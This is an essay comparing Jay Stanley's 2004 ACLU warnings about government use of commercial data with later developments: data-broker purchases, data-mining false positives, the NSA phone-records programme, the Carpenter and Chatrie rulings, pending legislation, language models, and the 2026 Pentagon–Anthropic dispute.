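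Stanley could reply that a government buying data needs only one willing seller. Customers may leave Apple if it cooperates too readily, but they cannot boycott a data broker, whose best customers include government agencies. If Apple refuses to share where a phone has been, an agency may be able to buy similar information from a broker that got it from an app.

Stanley could also repeat his claim that "even the most privacy-protective company is helpless" when it receives an official demand. Yahoo altered its spam filter in 2015 to comply with a court order to find e-mails containing a particular string of characters, according to CNAS's *What the U.S. Government Wants from Tech Firms* (2016). Microsoft, Google and Apple said they would fight such an order, but their chances were uncertain. The libertarian magazine Reason reported that the secret court which authorises intelligence surveillance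 received 1,856 requests in 2012 and refused none, though the government withdrew one. That record is little evidence of how a company's challenge would fare, because companies seldom took part in the proceedings. The National Research Council reported that officials attribute such high approval rates to agencies' careful screening of applications before filing.

But a company can keep data from the government by making it unreadable even to itself. When a phone maker encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, a court order to the company cannot produce the contents. Stanley did not foresee how widely companies would do this. But such encryption protects only some kinds of data, and companies that make their money from advertising have reason to keep the rest. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it* made this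 point about eight technology companies that called for surveillance reform after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of the agency's programmes in 2013. Whatever Congress did about the NSA, the companies would still have the infrastructure for watching people.

### What the Blue Cross search implies

Stanley's second conclusion is that mass surveillance "threatens freedom more than it threatens terrorists". This does not follow from the argument about limits, because surveillance could escape every legal restraint and still catch terrorists. The public might then decide it was worth having. Stanley says it won't catch them, because searching through hundreds of millions of lives is a very unreliable way to find "a one-in-a-billion terrorist". That figure is rhetorical, since it would imply less than one terrorist in the United States.

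In one of Stanley's examples, Blue Cross-Blue Shield of Michigan, a health insurer, checked 6 million records for terrorists and got 6,000 matches. Its employees investigated every match, and all were false. Stanley doesn't calculate a rate, but his figures give roughly one false match per 1,000 records. Aetna, another insurer, searched 13 million records and would not say how many false matches it found.

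Suppose 1,000 of the 290 million people in the United States had been real targets, and the government had run a search with the same error rate on the whole population. Even if the search had found every target, it would also have flagged about 290,000 innocent people, so only one flag in 291, or about 0.34 per cent, would have been correct.

The number of targets is invented, and assuming that the search finds them all is generous. The error rate comes from matching names against a list, which goes wrong mainly because people share names, so adding dates of birth would remove many of the false matches. A search for suspicious patterns of behaviour would make different mistakes, and its error rate could be much higher or lower.

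Even if the figures are roughly right, such a search could still be useful. A person picked at random would have a one in 290,000 chance of being a target, and a flag makes someone about a thousand times more likely to be one. That isn't nearly enough to justify an arrest or closing a bank account, but it might justify a quick look at a file. At one working day per flag, this checking would occupy roughly 1,300 investigators for a year. Outsourcing data collection therefore doesn't remove the shortage of watchers unless companies also do the checking, as Blue Cross did.

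### The case for data mining

Defenders of data mining knew this arithmetic. K. A. Taipale, who ran a technology policy research centre, gave the Senate almost the same example in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale imagined a test that was 99.9 per cent accurate and a population of 300 million that included 3,000 terrorists. The test would flag 2,997 of the terrorists and wrongly flag 299,997 other people.

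Taipale replied that any sensible system would go further. It would start with a group more likely than average to include terrorists and apply a cheap, broad test. It would then apply a more accurate and more expensive test only to the people the first test flagged. Finally, it would trace the contacts of anyone who still looked suspicious, to find targets the earlier tests had missed.

In the Blue Cross example, a second test that also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would cut the 290,000 false flags to about 290. If it again caught all 1,000 targets, nearly four flags in five would be correct. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, because a second check of the same names would flag the same innocent people again. The second test would therefore need different information, and the government would have to collect more data on 290,000 people, nearly all of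 them innocent. Taipale accepted that each stage reduces privacy, and said that only research on real systems could show whether the loss was acceptable.

In August 2001 the FBI learned that two al-Qaeda operatives, Khalid al-Midhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, were in the country. Mac Donald argued in City Journal that investigators with quick access to commercial records could have traced the other 17 hijackers from these two and a third who had overstayed a visa. Shared addresses led to Mohamed Atta and another pilot, a shared frequent-flyer number led to a fifth man, and a telephone number Atta had used to book flights led to five more.

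This is persuasive about the value of commercial records, but the investigators would have started with named suspects and worked outwards, as Stanley recommends, rather than searching everyone for suspicious patterns. Mac Donald's evidence for pattern searches is weaker. She points out that the airlines' profiling system flagged nine of the 19 hijackers on the day of the attacks, but we can't judge that result without knowing how many innocent passengers it also flagged that day.

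She also argued that a computer scan is not surveillance, because the computer does not understand what it reads and most records never reach a person. This is a fair answer for people whose records the computer passes over, but it does not apply to the 6,000 people in Michigan whose records went to an investigator.

Taipale (2003), in *Data Mining and Domestic Security*, proposed selective revelation as a safeguard for people in that position. The computer would search records with the names hidden, and an investigator could learn whose record it had flagged only by meeting a legal standard, before a judge where appropriate. A judge who knew that only one flag in 291 was correct would presumably refuse most requests. The method also depends on hiding identities securely, and the National Research Council later concluded that personal information in databases cannot be made fully anonymous.

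The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. Taipale quoted Stanley's earlier remark that the "dubious premise" of programmes like Total Information Awareness probably doomed them to failure. He replied that the possibility of failure was no reason for Congress to end research meant to find out whether they could work. Harper (2007), a privacy specialist at the Cato Institute, told the Senate that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to use data mining to find terrorists. Both positions are reasonable, because a government can pay for experiments on invented data without using an unproven system on the public.

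### Later evidence

The National Research Council recommended something close to that in 2008. It wanted agencies to do their research on artificial data and to test each programme's effectiveness before using it. It agreed with Stanley on the main question, concluding that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Data mining catches credit card fraud because banks see a lot of fraud and can keep correcting their models. Terrorist attacks are rare, terrorists try to hide, and the council wrote in its summary that little is known about which patterns indicate terrorist activity. The committee found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the programmes already in use. It still thought that counterterrorism agencies would need computer analysis tools to handle large amounts of data.

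The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act was a more direct test. A secret court ordered telephone companies to hand over their customers' call records daily. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. An analyst would start with a number with a suspected link to terrorism, find the numbers in contact with it, and repeat the process up to three steps out. If every number had 75 new contacts, a single search could reach more than 420,000 numbers. No company challenged the orders in court until after Snowden leaked one in June 2013, which supports Stanley's doubts that companies would resist.

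In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members recommended ending the programme. The other two opposed this, and one argued that the majority had defined usefulness too narrowly.

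The NSA programme failed because holding everyone's records added very little to what the FBI could learn by asking telephone companies about particular suspects. The false-alarm arithmetic doesn't explain the failure, because the NSA began with suspects instead of searching everyone for patterns. The failure is good evidence for Stanley's preference for working outwards from known leads, and it weakens Mac Donald's case for giving investigators bulk access to records.

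Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the records with the telephone companies, which searched them at the NSA's request. The NSA shut down the replacement in 2019. The oversight board reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have, leading to an investigation in one case.

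## How its warnings compare with what followed

Stanley wrote to raise an alarm, and he seldom said when something would happen or how to tell if it hadn't. Phrases such as "a truly Orwellian society" are too vague to check. But some of his claims, including a few he took from officials, are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| What Stanley wrote in 2004 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agencies buy data that the Privacy Act discourages them from collecting | The purchases grew and now include the locations of phones |
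| Airline reservation companies might sell travel records to the government | A clearinghouse owned by airlines sold them, and said in 2025 that it would stop |
| The law "will probably catch up" with technology | The Supreme Court protected phone location records in 2018 and 2026 but has not ruled on purchases |
| The government might make internet companies keep customer records | Congress never passed such a law |
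| The FBI might have to check the fingerprints of 26 million volunteers a year | A pilot programme checked roughly 105,000 people in eight years |
| Face recognition was "not up to the task" in airports | This was true then, but the technology improved greatly |

One of Stanley's two failed warnings was about a US law that would require internet providers to store customers' data in case the police wanted it. The European Union passed such a law in 2006, but its highest court struck it down in 2014. American companies kept enormous amounts of data anyway because advertisers would pay for it, so US agencies had less need for a law.

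### What agencies buy now

Agencies now buy records of where phones have been, as well as the kinds of files that brokers sold in 2004. Officials call all of this "commercially available information," a term for data, including personal data, that anyone can buy.

A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence reviewed these purchases in January 2022, and the government released the review in June 2023. The panel found that intelligence agencies bought a large amount of data, and that this data was useful but could be as sensitive as the results of targeted spying. It observed that no government could have made billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had much the same effect. Its first recommendation was that the agencies catalogue what they were buying.

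Much of the location data comes from ordinary apps. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, describes brokers such as SafeGraph buying it from the makers of weather apps, prayer apps and mobile games. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids phone and internet companies to sell sensitive customer data to government agencies but doesn't cover data brokers, which barely existed at the time. A company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to an agency. Stanley had described the same kind of gap in the Privacy Act.

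Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists some of the military's data purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Defense Intelligence Agency receives phone location data that includes Americans' phones. It told Congress in 2021 that its staff had searched the American records only five times in two and a half years.

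Stanley's most accurate specific warning was that the companies running airline reservation systems might "simply sell" the government access to passengers' travel histories. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that the Airlines Reporting Corporation, a ticket-payment clearinghouse owned by major airlines, was selling records to Customs and Border Protection. The company was not one of the reservation systems Stanley had in mind, but its records held much the same information, including names, itineraries and payment details for tickets bought through travel agencies. Under the contract, the customs agency was not to name the company as its source. After members of Congress objected, the company said in November 2025 that it would end the programme.

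The FBI has said less about what it buys. In 2023 its director testified that, to his knowledge, it was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans* reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, read this statement to the new director, Kash Patel, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked him to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel did not promise this. He replied that the FBI lawfully bought commercially available information, which had produced "some valuable intelligence". Wyden took this to mean that the FBI would buy location data, according to MediaPost's *Sen. Wyden Calls For Law Prohibiting Feds From Buying Consumer Data*. But FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) reports that an FBI spokesperson denied Patel had said this.

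Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, defended the purchases at the same hearing. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He also compared the data to rubbish left on the kerb, which police may search without a warrant under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. The first argument has some force, since a ban on agencies alone would leave marketers free to buy what the FBI could not. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute replied in FedScoop that Enterprise Rent-A-Car can't send armed agents to break down someone's door. The comparison with rubbish is weaker, because people know when they have put out their rubbish, but few know that an app is selling their movements.

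### The courts

Stanley expected the law to catch up eventually, as it had with the telephone, but he feared that agencies would use the delay to make new practices permanent. Both happened with phone location data.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from wireless companies without a warrant. The records logged his phone's approximate position about 101 times a day. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records were far more revealing than bank slips or dialled numbers, and because people don't really choose to share their locations when they can hardly live without a phone. The decision came 42 years after *Miller*, slightly longer than the Court had taken to change its position on wiretaps.

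The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant ordering Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was too limited to count as a search, and that users had chosen to turn on the tracking service.

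Six justices held that the police had conducted a search. Google recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 metres and estimate which floor it was on. The majority reasoned that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. It also said that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that Chatrie had knowingly traded his location for a service, much as a bank customer does with financial records. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google had already moved the data onto users' phones and said it could no longer answer such warrants.

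Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved the government buying data. Agencies argue that the Fourth Amendment limits what the government can force a company to hand over, not what it can buy from a willing seller. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this view of *Carpenter* in 2021. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement also claims location data raises no constitutional problem when it is tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number. They call this claim spurious because buyers can link the ID back to a person, and they think the reasoning in *Chatrie* should cover bought data too.

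The wording of *Chatrie* leaves room to argue over whether agencies intrude on privacy when they buy location records. The Court says in one place that police intrude when they "demand" the records, which favors the agencies because a purchase isn't a demand. Elsewhere it says that police intrude when they "access" them, which would include buying them. The second reading fits the Court's reasoning better, since paying for a record doesn't make it less revealing. But a court could still decide that a broker that collected the data for its own business was not searching anyone on the government's behalf. A test case may be slow to arrive, because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data.

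### Congress

Congress could settle the question sooner. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. In March 2026 a bipartisan group introduced an updated Government Surveillance Reform Act with a similar ban, and it was still pending that summer. Congress did pass a narrower restriction in 2024, which forbids brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other foreign adversaries but does not stop them from selling it to the FBI.

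The intelligence agencies adopted their own rules in 2024. The rules call for extra protection for sensitive data but, as Just Security points out, let each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether the rules were still in place.

Stanley also wanted a general privacy law that covered companies. Congress still hasn't passed one, though about 20 states have. California has set up a website where residents can tell every registered data broker to delete their records, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. The website is more promising than the ACLU's no-spy pledge because consumers can use it against brokers they have never heard of.

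### What language models add

Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, make bought data easier to use because they can read, summarise and draw inferences from unstructured records. Earlier tools, such as one the software company Palantir supplied to ICE, mostly joined records that shared a name, telephone number or other identifier, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can work directly from posts, transcripts and reports.

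Just Security describes studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in published interviews, even though researchers had removed identifying details. Other studies found that models could infer people's politics from text that did not state them. An analyst could therefore search a dataset for people likely to join a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally, without first having a suspect. Just Security presents this as a risk, not as something the Pentagon is known to have done.

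Models also make mistakes, often while sounding confident. One study of five models found that they overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Models have improved greatly since OpenAI warned in 2023 that one of its own could be "confidently wrong", but better models may not solve the problem of verifying someone's opinions. Blue Cross staff could check whether each of the 6,000 customers matched to a list of terrorists was the person listed, but nobody can check in the same way whether someone holds "unAmerican" views. Analysts may also trust a model too readily, because they could face more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one.

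Stanley later argued in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a 2019 ACLU report, that software could relieve the shortage of human watchers by monitoring footage from millions of cameras that no one had time to view. In March 2025 he wrote that large AI models were making such software much more powerful. An operator can now describe what to look for in ordinary words, instead of relying on a program trained to recognise a fixed set of objects.

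If he is right, the government has less need for reports from truck drivers and boaters. It still needs companies for their data, and now also for their models.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed over how the Pentagon could use such a model. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on the military's classified systems under a contract that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff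 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. Using it would have been close to conscription in the ordinary sense.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the contract limits were unnecessary because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. The principle behind this is reasonable, that elected officials and courts, not suppliers, should decide what the military may do. But a ban on mass surveillance offers little protection while the Pentagon does not count buying Americans' data as surveillance. Amodei objected that the government could legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and that AI could turn them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

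OpenAI took a middle course by accepting the Pentagon's terms on lawful use, then amending its agreement in March to rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The amendment addresses the gap Amodei described, but it covers only intentional surveillance, and outsiders can't check what happens on a classified network.

Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explained that the company sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws to designate it a risk. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic again in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. In Washington, an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation,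 finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was weighing its options. The Washington ruling was enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

The other companies' actions lend some support to Stanley's claim that government and corporate power were becoming aligned. In May eight of them, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, reached deals to put their AI on classified networks for lawful use. The 2004 report quotes Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive at the time, predicting a global database run by Oracle and saying "we're going to track everything". The treatment of Anthropic also gives other suppliers a reason to avoid a similar fight.

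Anthropic fits the claim badly, since it risked a government contract and other customers to keep its limits. In *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also objected to the September ruling. But Anthropic was hardly an opponent of the security agencies. It had loosened its terms for national security work, and its surveillance limit protected only Americans. The Pentagon kept pursuing a contract after calling the company a risk, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Both sides wanted to do business but disagreed about who would set the limits.

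### What Stanley missed or underrated

Stanley warned that the FBI was trying to turn mobile phones into "location tracking bugs", but he expected this to happen through the phone networks, under surveillance law. He didn't foresee that app makers would collect people's locations themselves and sell them to advertisers. He could hardly have predicted this in 2004, when the iPhone was three years away and Facebook had only just opened to university students. Automated advertising is similarly missing from the ACLU's pizza video, in which a clerk reads the customer's records aloud. Online advertisers usually bid for a customer's attention by computer, without anyone reading the file or the customer noticing.

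Social media also made informants less necessary, because many people now publish their political views under their own names. The intelligence review released in 2023 mentions an FBI contract for social media alerts.

Stanley's remark about face recognition was accurate when he made it. In government tests, the best software failed to find a matching photograph in 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and about 0.2 per cent in 2018. Those tests used good photographs. Police using poorer ones have arrested the wrong people, including Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held in 2020 and the ACLU later represented. In 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE officers were using a phone app to identify people by their faces.

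The paper's largest omission is immigration enforcement. Stanley wrote almost entirely about terrorism. He named the immigration service only in a list of ChoicePoint's customers, and he discussed immigrants as a group only because they are more likely to make large purchases in cash. LexisNexis, which bought both ChoicePoint and Seisint, signed a contract with ICE in 2021, and ICE searched the company's database more than a million times in seven months. In 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had used phone location data they bought without following the department's privacy rules. Stanley had warned that counterterrorism powers would spread to other work, but his main example was money laundering.
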